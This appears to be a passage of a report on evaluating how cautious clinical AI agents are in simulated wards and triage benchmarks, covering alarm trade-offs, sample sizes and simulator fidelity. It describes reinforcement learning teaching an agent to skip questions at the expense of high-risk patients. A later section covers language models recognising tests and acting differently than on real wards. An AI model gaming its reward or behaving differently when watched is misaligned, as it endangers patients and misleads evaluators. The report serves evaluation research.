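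When an experimenter compares two settings of one agent, the useful figure is the number of extra alarms for each extra emergency caught. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* gives an example from a 24-bed ward for older patients, where adding one more trigger to the score would catch about one more event every ten days but also raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. False alarms affect safety as well as workload. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies of alerting found mainly negative effects, and staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off.

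An agent commits prematurely when it chooses a final action without the findings needed to support it. The action may still be correct, so an experimenter has to check what the agent asked as well as what it chose. In one case in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, a triage system listed meningitis as a possible diagnosis in 14 of 20 runs, but it asked about neck stiffness, a classic sign of meningitis, in only two. It rated the patient two levels less urgent than in the hospital record.

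Excessive questioning is the opposite error. The simplest measure of it is the number of questions an agent asks beyond those the oracle would ask, counted separately for low-risk patients, who have the least to gain from extra questions.

### A single setting or the whole trade-off

An agent may miss many emergencies because it fails to recognise them, or because it recognises them but requires too much certainty before acting. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same written cases to find out which cause was responsible.

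They asked several language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is r times as costly as a needless referral, an agent minimising expected cost should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

1 / (1 + r).

For r = 10, the threshold is about 9%. In the ward example, a missed deterioration loses 86 points more than a call and a needless call loses 4 points, so r is 21.5 and the threshold is 4.4%, as found earlier. The formula also works in reverse, and Yamin and colleagues estimated the cost ratio implied by a model's probabilities and recommendations.

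The models were good at ranking patients by urgency, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the health tool. When the team told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it referred roughly 1.5 times as large a share of emergencies as the tool did, with no more needless referrals. Too high a threshold for referral therefore seems to explain much of the tool's failure. It does not explain all of it, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The team could not test the tool itself, and OpenAI has not published its exact settings.

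Instructions of this kind work better on some models than others. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, GPT-5-mini with little or no reasoning hardly adjusted to them, and two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than requested.

Comparing models at one setting can therefore confuse skill with caution. According to *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of under-triage but a relatively high rate of over-triage, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of over-triage but missed more of the urgent cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also reports that fewer missed emergencies went together with more over-triage. A single result per model cannot show whether the models differ in their ability to recognise emergencies or only in where they set the threshold.

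Yamin and colleagues recommend reporting the whole trade-off curve. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* plots one for a children's intensive-care unit, showing the share of emergencies caught against alerts per patient-day at every threshold. In a small environment, the experimenter can draw such a curve by changing the penalty for a missed emergency, or the α of a CVaR agent, and recomputing or retraining the policy each time. Two agents on the same curve differ only in caution. An agent whose curve is higher throughout catches more emergencies for the same number of calls.

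### Three environments with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz measured the whole procedure, from the first question to the final action. In each of their three environments, a program draws a hidden condition and a set of yes-or-no findings that the agent can ask about before it acts.

In medication refills, the agent can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, and must choose among five actions, including approving, changing and refusing the prescription. In acute diagnosis, it can ask about 18 findings in a patient with chest or abdominal pain and chooses among five actions, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In dose titration, it can ask about six findings and chooses whether to give no blood thinner, a reduced dose or a full dose, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed.

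The reward is

R = U − 0.03n,

where U is the value of the chosen action for the patient's hidden condition and n is the number of questions. In the case of abdominal pain described earlier, the oracle's four questions and emergency treatment earned 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. The agent trained only on outcomes most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which earned 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. Murphy and Saenz chose the U values themselves, and clinical experts have not validated them.

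Before training, the oracle was compared with the best fixed action taken without any questions, to check that asking questions was worthwhile. The oracle's average reward was 0.161 higher in diagnosis but only 0.075 higher in titration, so even perfect questioning could add little in titration.

They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each case, and training strengthens the behaviour found in the attempts that score above the group's average. Outcome-only training used R as the reward. A second method added credit for informative questions:

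training reward = U − 0.03n + λ × (total reduction in uncertainty).

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the probability distribution over the possible hidden conditions. It is zero when the answers so far leave only one possibility. λ sets how much credit each reduction in uncertainty earns. A repeated question earns none because its answer doesn't change the probabilities. A third method trained the two halves of the task separately, rewarding the model in one phase for gathering evidence that identified the condition and in the other for choosing well from that evidence. In the final test, all agents were scored with R alone, so credit for reducing uncertainty did not count.

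### What training did to the diagnostic agent

The test had 60 diagnostic cases, with 12 attempts at each. "High-risk support" in the table below is the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of the 12 attempts came within 0.03 points of the oracle's reward. The oracle asked an average of 3.9 questions.

| Agent | Overall value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
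| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, final version | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward by 0.034 points but made the agent worse for high-risk patients. More than half of the gain, about 0.02 points, came from asking about 0.7 fewer questions per case. The reward for high-risk patients fell by 0.062 points each, but this lowered the average by only about 0.002 because just 2 of the 60 patients were high-risk.

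Credit for informative questions gave a higher overall value and kept the high-risk value close to that of the untrained model. But the agent still asked only about half as many questions as the oracle, and only 1.1 to 1.5 on the high-risk cases. The best evidence for this method comes from the 35 moderate-risk patients, for whom support rose from 0.38 with outcome-only training to 0.67. The average gain in overall value is less certain, because Murphy and Saenz ran both methods three times from different random starts and the ranges overlapped.

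Training in separate phases briefly produced the best results for high-risk patients, but Murphy and Saenz picked that version by its score on the test cases, which inflates its results. By the end of training, this advantage had disappeared and the agent was asking even more questions. The version they picked came close to the oracle's reward in only 4% of low-risk cases, down from 48%, because it kept investigating patients who needed nothing. Murphy and Saenz ran this method only once.

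With two high-risk patients, support in a single run can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The untrained model succeeded with one of them. Two of the three outcome-only runs kept that success and one lost it, so the average fell from 0.5 to 0.33. The apparent collapse in high-risk support therefore comes from one patient in one run, and Murphy and Saenz treat it as an illustration.

Support is also a poor measure of safety because it requires only one good attempt in 12. An agent that handles a patient properly only one time in five has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, but on a ward it would get only one attempt.

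### Caution learned from examples and then lost

In the refill environment, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 example conversations that showed it what to ask. Its high-risk value rose from 0.151 to 0.195, and it asked 2.8 questions per case, up from 2.2. But its overall value fell from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because it investigated low-risk patients too much.

Reinforcement learning then reduced the caution. With outcome-only training, the overall value rose to 0.431, but the number of questions fell to 1.3 and the high-risk value fell to 0.032, far below that of the untrained model. Giving credit for informative questions hardly helped. The overall value was 0.415, the number of questions was 1.6 and the high-risk value was 0.043. High-risk support stayed at 1.00 throughout, so anyone relying on that measure would have missed the loss. These results come from one run per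 method and seven high-risk patients.

In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk conversations from the diagnostic examples, leaving too few examples of emergencies. They tested the resulting model on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. Its overall value was 0.337, but its high-risk value was −0.285. The overall value was higher than any in the table above, although it came from a different set of cases.

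Reinforcement learning with credit for asking questions raised the high-risk value to 0.092 but cut the share of high-risk patients with at least one near-oracle attempt from 1.00 to 0.14. The agent avoided the worst outcomes more often but almost never followed the best procedure. Training in separate phases raised the high-risk value to 0.040 but made the agent ask low-risk patients far too many questions. Neither method made up for the missing examples.

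### Too little credit and too much

Murphy and Saenz varied λ, the weight on informative questions, in the titration environment. The oracle asked 2.77 questions on average. "High-clot value" is the average reward for the six test patients at high risk of a clot.

| λ | Overall value | Questions | Attempts with one question | High-clot value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.627 |
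| 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.446 |

A useful question in this environment reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 units. At λ = 0.03, it earns about 0.01 points of credit, less than its 0.03-point penalty, so the agent still gains by skipping questions that would not improve its decision enough. At λ = 0.1, the credit and penalty roughly cancel. At λ = 0.2, the credit is about 0.066 points, more than the penalty, so the agent gains by asking even when no answer could change the treatment. The right weight depends on the task, since the diagnostic agent asked too few questions at λ = 0.2.

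Murphy and Saenz describe the agent trained at λ = 0.1 as the best calibrated because the average number of questions it asked was close to the oracle's. But it asked one question in 62% of attempts, so it must have averaged more than five in the rest, in an environment with only six findings. The average combines attempts in which the agent asked too little with attempts in which it asked about nearly everything. Experimenters should therefore compare the agent's number of questions with the oracle's case by case.

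The last column can also mislead. The agent with the best result for high-clot patients also asked the fewest questions. An agent that readily gives strong blood thinners will do well with patients who are likely to clot, regardless of what it has learned about them, but it endangers patients who are likely to bleed. When both too much and too little treatment can cause harm, a study should report a separate result for each group at risk.

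### How many high-risk patients a test needs

Suppose an agent fails each high-risk episode independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is inaccurate for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

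| High-risk episodes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if an agent had handled both high-risk diagnostic patients perfectly, its true failure rate could have been 78%. To show that the rate is below 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 high-risk episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the experimenter needs about 475 episodes.

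Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups. So if an agent completes 300 episodes without a failure, and 10 of them involve high-risk patients, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% overall but 26% for high-risk patients.

At a rate of 2 in 60, an experimenter would have to generate about 9,000 cases to get 300 high-risk ones. Having the simulator generate high-risk patients directly requires far fewer cases. The experimenter can then report their results separately and give each group its realistic weight when calculating an overall average.

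An agent can also easily get a clean record in a small test by luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a 100-episode simulated exam for robot skills that allows no safety aborts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes 37% of the time. If a developer submits three versions with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. A good skill can also fail by luck. Two skills each had one abort in the exam, but on 300 new layouts one had an abort rate of about zero and the other about 1%.

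The formula requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues restart the simulator for every episode, with a newly drawn starting state and new random noise. Running one patient 300 times bounds the failure rate for that patient only, and the 12 attempts at each of Murphy and Saenz's two high-risk cases still represent two patients. The 64 emergencies in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis are similarly limited because they amount to 16 variations on each of four written cases.

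Comparing two agents usually takes more patients than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, an experimenter needs about 430 high-risk patients per agent. Giving both agents the same patients and the same random draws can reduce this number.

### When one safety failure cancels the score

With a reward such as U − 0.03n, an agent can make up for harm to a few patients by asking far fewer questions. *HealthCraft*, the simulated emergency department described earlier, prevents this trade within an episode. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, some marked as safety-critical. If the agent fails any safety-critical criterion, its reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of all criteria it meets. For example, an agent that meets 10 of 11 criteria scores 0.91 if the one it fails is about paperwork, but zero if it fails by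 giving a blood thinner to a patient with a suspected tear in the aorta.

The benchmark has 195 tasks with 2,255 criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. Their average rewards were 0.634 and 0.546, but these averages obscure how often an attempt scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 24.8% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%.

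On tasks with many steps, those shares fell to 1.0% and zero, partly because longer tasks have more safety criteria to meet. An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, meets all of them only 60% of the time when there are ten. Safety-failure rates are therefore hard to compare between short and long tasks. The rule also gives a minor lapse the same score as a lethal one if the designer has marked both as safety-critical.

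The criteria determine whether such a score favours caution. Most of the original tasks called for action, such as ordering a scan or admitting the patient, so an agent that over-treats everyone could look safe. The designer later added ten tasks in which the agent should hold back. Agents met 96% of the "did not order this" criteria, which is unsurprising because an agent that does nothing meets them all. The designer warns that rewarding these criteria in training could teach a model to avoid specific errors without improving its judgement.

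The new tasks nevertheless exposed two dangerous errors. In four of six attempts, a model started an insulin infusion for a patient whose blood had become acidic from alcohol and starvation but whose blood sugar was normal. In two of six, a model ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a patient whose stroke-like symptoms came from low blood sugar.

HealthCraft can't measure the harm of waiting, because a patient's condition does not change between the agent's actions. An agent that takes 40 steps to order an urgent antibiotic finds the patient as ill as at the start.

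Its scores also depend on the grading software. A language model judges most of the criteria. The designer re-checked 44 of these criteria against the log of the agents' actions and found that 63 of 264 verdicts disagreed with it. In 46 of the 63, the judge had credited an action that did not appear in the log. After the designer fixed six software faults in an earlier version of the environment, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546 and Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. Where the simulator records an action, checking the log directly is safer than relying on the judge.

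### Detection against alert burden on recorded stays

ICUGuardian, an agent that reassesses intensive-care patients every hour, has a scoring system built around alerts. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, tested it by replaying 100 recorded stays. They defined 442 events that it should detect, including the start of a major treatment, the failure of several organs and a single dangerous reading. They then reported the share of events detected, the share of alerts that matched an event, and the number of alerts per detected event. For deterioration involving several organs, an alert had to come within two hours of the event, and the results were as follows:

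| Method | Events detected | Alerts per detected event |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 84.6% | 45.3 |
| Fixed thresholds, no repeat for 12 hours | 69.7% | 5.9 |
| The same language model working alone | 13.1% | 9.9 |
| ICUGuardian | 71.4% | 2.6 |

Fixed thresholds catch the most events, but they raise 45 alerts for each one, which is too many to be workable. A 12-hour pause between repeat alerts removes most of that burden without any clinical judgement. ICUGuardian has its own filter, which withholds a repeat alert unless the problem has worsened or returned. The language model working alone had no such filter, so comparing the two doesn't separate better judgement from better filtering. To compare judgement, an experimenter should give every agent the same filter and count the emergencies whose alerts the filter suppresses. ICUGuardian failed to anticipate 13 treatments, one of them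 because of its filter.

ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of the 61 treatment starts with 271 alerts, while the language model alone anticipated 41.0% with 876. Of ICUGuardian's 271 alerts, 195 had no matching event, but some of these may have been justified. In 128 cases the patient never received the treatment, but in 83 of those a relevant measurement was abnormal at the time of the alert. The records contain what clinicians did, which is not always what the patient needed, and the replayed patients could not respond to an alert. A simulator with a hidden patient state could classify each of these alerts as justified or not.

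Yang and colleagues also asked three intensive-care physicians to rate the timing of 46 alerts, and 82.6% of the ratings were acceptable or better. The researchers had paired each of these alerts with a treatment the patient received, so the ratings are weak evidence about the 128 alerts that were not followed by such a treatment.

The sampling also favoured stays that contained events, which makes the alert burden look lighter than it would be on an ordinary unit. Of ICUGuardian's 319 alerts for deterioration in several organs, 91 had no corresponding event during the stay. If events were a tenth as common, and those 91 alerts remained while the other 228 fell to a tenth, the number of alerts per detected event would rise from 2.6 to about 9.

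## How much fidelity a conclusion about caution needs

Every count of missed emergencies or needless calls depends on numbers that someone put into the simulator, and some of those numbers will be wrong. Fidelity is how closely a part of the simulator matches the real thing it represents. Improving it is worth the effort only where a mismatch could change the answer to the experimenter's question, so the same simulator can be good enough to support one conclusion about caution but not another.

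### What each kind of claim requires

To claim that an algorithm works as designed, an experimenter needs a correct program and a known best policy, but the simulated ward doesn't have to resemble a real one. In a webinar for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Pathmanathan (2024) separates verification, which checks that the software implements the model correctly, from validation, which compares the model with the real world. The claim that an algorithm works as designed needs only verification. In the earlier ward example, calling after every alarm should average 1.89 points an hour, so the average over a million simulated hours should be within about 0.015 points of that. A much larger gap means there is a bug.

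To support a claim that one agent is more cautious than another, a simulator must rank the two correctly across plausible settings, even if their scores are off. Errors that affect both agents alike tend to cancel. If every simulated patient is slightly too healthy, both agents will miss fewer emergencies and the better one will usually stay ahead. An error that favours one agent's habits can change the ranking. For example, ICU-Sepsis averages rare treatments, which protects whichever agent tries more of them. Choudhary and colleagues intend ICU-Sepsis only for evaluating learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

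A claim about how often patients will come to harm needs accurate rates for the patients the agent will treat. Suppose the simulated alarm catches 90% of deteriorations, but the ward's alarm catches only 60%. An agent that calls only after alarms will then miss 20 deteriorations in 1,000 hours on the ward, instead of the 5 the hospital planned for. This can happen even though the program is correct, and the agent may still rank above other agents.

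### The ward example with a weaker alarm

The weaker alarm also affects which decisions are best. In the original example, the expected-cost agent and the agent that applied CVaR hour by hour at α = 25% both called after an alarm and waited after silence.

With the weaker alarm and the same 5% chance of deteriorating each hour, the alarm sounds in 22% of hours, made up of 3% in which the patient is deteriorating and 19% in which the patient is stable. The belief that the patient is deteriorating is therefore 3/22, or 13.6%, after an alarm. The other 78% of hours are silent and include the 2% in which the alarm misses a deterioration, so the belief after silence is 2/78, or 2.6%, about four times the old figure of 0.65%.

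The expected-cost agent calls when its belief exceeds 4.4%, so its best choice is unchanged. Its mean cost rises from 1.89 to 3.18 points an hour, which is still below the 4.50 for calling every hour. A designer who modeled the alarm incorrectly would therefore have chosen the right policy anyway.

The CVaR agent's threshold of 1.1% is between the old belief after silence and the new one. Under its rule, where lower scores are better, waiting after silence now scores 10.3, about twice the 5.0 for calling, so the agent should call every hour. If its designer tuned it on the old figure, it keeps waiting after silence and misses 40% of deteriorations.

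The table shows how much each number in the original example would have to change, with the others fixed, before each agent should start calling every hour.

| Number in the simulator | Original value | Expected-cost agent switches | CVaR agent (α = 25%) switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations the alarm catches | 90% | below 29% | below 83% |
| Chance of deteriorating each hour | 5% | above 27% | above 8.2% |
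| Cost of a missed deterioration | 100 | above 622 | above 163 |
| Stable patients who set off the alarm | 20% | above 89% | above 53% |

The risk-averse (CVaR) agent has much less room for error in every row, and the tightest limits are on the figures for rare events, which are also the hardest to measure. If a hospital has seen the alarm catch 27 of 30 deteriorations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. That range is narrow enough to determine the expected-cost agent's best choice, but not the CVaR agent's. The false-alarm rate, which a hospital can measure in a few days, could more than double without changing either agent's best choice.

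A wrong figure for the share of deteriorations the alarm catches matters most for agents whose switching point lies within the range of plausible values. In this example, the moderately cautious agent is one of them. A more risk-averse agent can be less affected. At α = 5%, the agent calls every hour unless the alarm catches about 97% of deteriorations, so it behaves the same at 60% and at 90%.

### Which parts of the simulator matter most

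Engineers who train robots in simulation face the same problem. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap as an agent's performance in the simulator minus its performance in reality, on the same measure. They trace the gap to differences in what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the world changes and how the designer wrote the reward. A simulated ward differs from a real one in all four ways, but the four are not equally important for caution.

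The frequency and severity of rare events most need to be accurate, for the reasons in the table. A designer can model only roughly how a stable patient's pulse drifts overnight if the drift doesn't affect the chance of a missed bleed.

The most important feature of sensor errors is whether they persist. Suppose a patient's condition stays the same for two hours and the original alarm is silent in both. If the alarm's misses are independent, the belief that the patient is deteriorating falls to 0.08%. If a loose sensor that causes a miss in the first hour also causes one in the second, the belief is 0.8%, ten times as high. The appropriate amount of caution after a long silence could therefore differ between two simulators with the same hourly error rate.

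Delays can change the kind of caution an agent shows. Suppose slower staff raise the penalty for making a deteriorating patient wait for the clinician from 10 points to 35. After an alarm, the expected-cost agent still calls the clinician. The CVaR agent now treats without help, because treating scores 30 and calling scores 30.8, where lower is better. It does this even though four in five patients with an alarm are stable. An experimenter who assumed a prompt clinician would have concluded that the CVaR agent asks for help.

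Penalties for errors are different because they often have no true value for the simulator to match. No measurement can establish how many needless calls are as bad as one missed bleed, and clinicians may reasonably disagree. Reporting results over a range of penalty ratios is better than defending one.

Staff response is the hardest part to simulate, and it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the first agent calls staff only after an alarm and they answer every call, while the second calls every hour and they answer only 85% of its calls. With the original alarm, the first agent leaves 10% of deteriorations unattended and the second leaves 15%. In a simulator where staff answer every call, the second agent would leave none unattended and would rank higher.

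An agent's success can also hide a problem from staff. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor readings. The agency warns that such a device may, for example, keep a patient's blood pressure stable by steadily increasing the dose. The monitor's alarm then never sounds, and staff may not notice that the patient is getting worse.

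### Checking how far a ranking holds

The simplest check is a sweep, which reruns the comparison across the plausible range of each uncertain number. Varying one number at a time can miss combinations that change the correct action. The CVaR agent should still wait after silence if either the alarm catches 86% of deteriorations or the hourly risk is 6.5%. If both are true, its belief that the patient is deteriorating reaches 1.2% after silence, and it should call. In a small environment, a computer can recalculate the oracle for thousands of such combinations.

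The experimenter should also decide whether to retrain the agent at each setting. Retraining shows which behaviour would be best at that setting, while keeping the agent fixed shows what happens when its designer was wrong about the setting, as is usual on a new ward. The CVaR agent looks safe if it is retuned for the weaker alarm and unsafe if it isn't.

A sweep can't reveal an error in the simulator's structure, such as a missing complication. To find one, the experimenter needs a second simulator built on different assumptions. The FDA notes that manufacturers generally use one patient model to design a controller and another to evaluate it. The design model may include only the basic response to treatment, while the evaluation model adds other organs and interactions. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if they share data or equations, since they may share mistakes too.

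Developers sometimes vary the simulator's settings during training, a method called domain randomisation, so that the agent learns to cope with many versions of the world. Da and colleagues note that too much variation can destabilise training. The method also doesn't replace an independent test, because a test that draws its settings from the same ranges as the training can't show how the agent behaves outside them.

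Worst-case evaluation replaces a grid of settings with a mathematical limit on how wrong the simulator could be. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let every transition probability rise or fall by up to a chosen factor Λ, and then find the worst value a policy could have. For a single decision, with costs in place of their rewards, the result is

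worst expected cost = (1/Λ) E[C] + (1 − 1/Λ) CVaR_τ(C), where τ = 1/(1 + Λ).

At Λ = 1, the experimenter trusts the simulator completely and the formula gives the ordinary mean. As Λ grows, the formula gives more weight to a smaller share of the worst outcomes.

In the ward example, the uncertain probability is the belief after silence. With the original alarm, waiting has an expected cost of 0.65. At Λ = 4, τ is 20% and the CVaR is 3.27, so the worst expected cost is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 3.27, or about 2.6. This is almost the same as the cost of waiting with the weaker alarm, which raised the belief by a factor of 3.9. Calling costs at least 4 points, so the expected-cost agent should still wait, and should start calling only if the experimenter allows for an error factor above about 6.8.

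The formula also shows why the CVaR agent's risk aversion did not protect it from the wrong alarm figure. CVaR at 25% gives a rare bad outcome up to four times its normal weight. That weight can make the agent risk-averse when its probabilities are correct, or allow for a fourfold error in them, but not both. To do both in this example, the agent would need an α of about 6%, and it would then call every hour even with the original alarm.

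Worst-case evaluation has two weaknesses as a test of caution. It multiplies the simulator's probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero however large Λ is, and the experimenter has to add missing complications by hand. It also allows the worst error at every step, which can make its result for a long episode far too pessimistic. Bennett and colleagues leave the choice of Λ to the user, so a study should justify the value it uses with data, such as the uncertainty in the alarm's measured catch rate.

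The most useful result of these checks is the point where the ranking reverses. A study of the ward example could report that calling after alarms has a lower mean cost than calling every hour as long as the alarm catches more than 29% of deteriorations. A hospital can then check whether its own alarm is above or below that threshold. It could not learn this from an average over many simulated wards.

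### How regulators scale the evidence

Regulators and engineers have formalized the idea that fidelity depends on the question. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. Under this standard, the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on it and on the consequences if that decision is wrong. The 2018 edition still appears to be current, since a March 2026 ASME brochure links to it.

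The FDA's final guidance on computational modelling (November 2023) builds on this standard. A manufacturer starts with a question of interest, which must be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" It then states the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. In his webinar, Pathmanathan gives the example of a manufacturer validating a model against physical samples. It could test one sample, several, or enough to draw statistical conclusions, and a higher model risk justifies testing more.

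For the surgical ward, one question might be whether an agent calls within an hour of a bleed starting, even when the alarm misses 40% of bleeds. If developers use the simulator only to choose which of two agents goes on to silent running, a wrong answer wastes time but harms nobody, because clinicians don't see the output. If the simulator is the only evidence for letting the agent work unsupervised, its influence is high and an error could kill a patient. The same simulator could be adequate for the first decision but fall far short for the second.

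The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or physiological mechanisms, but not standalone statistical or machine-learning models. It would cover a simulator like UVA/Padova, but not a table of transitions counted from records or a patient played by a language model. The FDA also doesn't set a general threshold for how much evidence is enough. Developers of the excluded simulators can still borrow the method, but they can't cite the guidance as an endorsement of their models.

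The closed-loop guidance, finalized in September 2023, covers work closer to that of a clinical agent. The FDA recommends stress tests with noisy or missing sensor readings, failed pumps, worst-case delivery rates and patients whose response changes because of another treatment. Manufacturers can also connect the real device to a simulated patient, which may expose delays that a purely virtual test leaves out. The agency is more doubtful about simulating users, because it considers their behaviour difficult to predict and says some automation errors may appear only when people use the device in realistic conditions.

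Neither document was written for language-model agents. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the discussion paper again grades risk by the device's autonomy, from giving information to acting fully on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Testing would begin with non-clinical benchmarks and continue with clinical confirmation, such as silent running or a prospective study. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the proposed benchmarks would count both under-escalation and over-escalation as failures.

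### When a language model recognises the test

An agent that receives only numbers can't distinguish a simulated ward from a real one if the numbers follow the same patterns. A language model also processes the wording. A case with four tidy vital signs, one hidden problem and a short menu of actions looks like an exam question, and a model that recognises it as a test may act differently than it would on a ward. The layout of the chart and other details can therefore change the agent's behaviour even if they have no effect on the oracle policy.

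It is hard to predict how recognising a simulation will change a model's behaviour. The model might call for help more often because it expects a safety test to reward caution, or less often because no real patient can be hurt. If its written reasoning remarks that the case looks artificial, that shows the model recognised the simulation, but not that this changed its decision. A model can also recognise a simulation without writing it down. Evidence that a model recognises other kinds of safety test does not establish that it recognises a simulated ward, or that it would treat patients there differently.

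An experimenter can test whether the format of the readings affects the agent's caution by keeping the hidden state, probabilities and random draws fixed and changing only the presentation. One version shows the readings alone, and another puts them in an ordinary-looking chart with routine notes, irrelevant results and many patients to whom nothing happens. If the agent misses 5% of bleeds in the bare version and 10% in the chart version, testing only the bare version would understate the chart version's miss rate by half.

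Such a difference could come from recognition, but also from the long chart being harder to read. To help separate these causes, a third version can keep the chart and add a sentence saying that the patient is simulated. If the miss rate falls back towards 5%, the model's belief about whether the patient is real probably caused the difference. If it stays near 10%, the model may be overlooking information, or it may already have suspected a simulation. As calculated earlier, detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes about 430 high-risk patients per version.

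How much it matters that a model recognises the test again depends on the claim. An experimenter who wants to know whether a language model can follow a stated cost ratio may not mind. Recognition is a serious problem for a ranking if one model notices more often than another, because the model that looks more cautious may only be better at spotting tests. For a claim about rates of harm, the experimenter needs real cases, which silent running supplies. If the agent calls much less often for live patients than for simulated patients with similar readings, that would be a reason to distrust the simulated result.

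## What happened when simulated results met patients, users and physical tests

Researchers rarely test the same clinical agent both in a simulator and on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their agents in a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied only on stored records. Forty-three of the studies used data resampled into fixed time blocks. In the team's own simulated diabetes trial, this practice made retrospective evaluation far too optimistic.

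The three human trials covered deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, glucose control in type 2 diabetes, and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. The review lists a retrospective evaluation for each, but no simulated trial. The diabetes agent came closest to having one, because its designers used a method that learns a model of how patients respond, but the review records no separate test of the finished agent in a simulator. Both studies that used a simulator tested insulin dosing in UVA/Padova, the type 1 diabetes simulator, and neither included a human trial. Going by the review, none of the 50 studies compared an agent's simulated results with its results in patients.

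The available comparisons come from other work, on insulin pumps, medical chatbots and surgical robots. Few of them measured caution directly, but they show where simulated results tend to be wrong.

### UVA/Padova and the problem of low glucose

UVA/Padova has the best-documented history. After the FDA accepted the 2008 version in place of animal trials, developers could go from simulation to human trials of closed-loop systems, which read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump automatically. Patients in those trials had far more episodes of low glucose than the simulator had predicted. The simulator's designers then made the correction for low glucose described earlier, and in 2014 they compared the simulator with trial data.

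The simulator had therefore passed a regulator's review while still wrong about the outcome a cautious dosing agent most needs to avoid, and only human trials exposed the error.

A later test used a related method called replay, which here means building a simulator from one real person's recorded data and then changing the treatment. The simulated person responds to the change, unlike the patients in the recorded hospital stays described earlier. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, 2024) took its data from a randomised trial in which people used hybrid and fully closed-loop automated insulin systems in turn. A hybrid system leaves part of the mealtime dosing to the user, while a fully closed-loop system does not.

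Researchers built 64 simulators, one for each pairing of a person with a system. They then ran each simulated person on the other system and compared the results with what had happened in the trial. For the hybrid system, simulated time in the target glucose range was 84.89%, against 84.31% observed. For the fully closed-loop system, it was 76.58%, against 77.41% observed. Time above the range also matched, as did two indices of the risk from high and low glucose, but time below the range failed the test for agreement.

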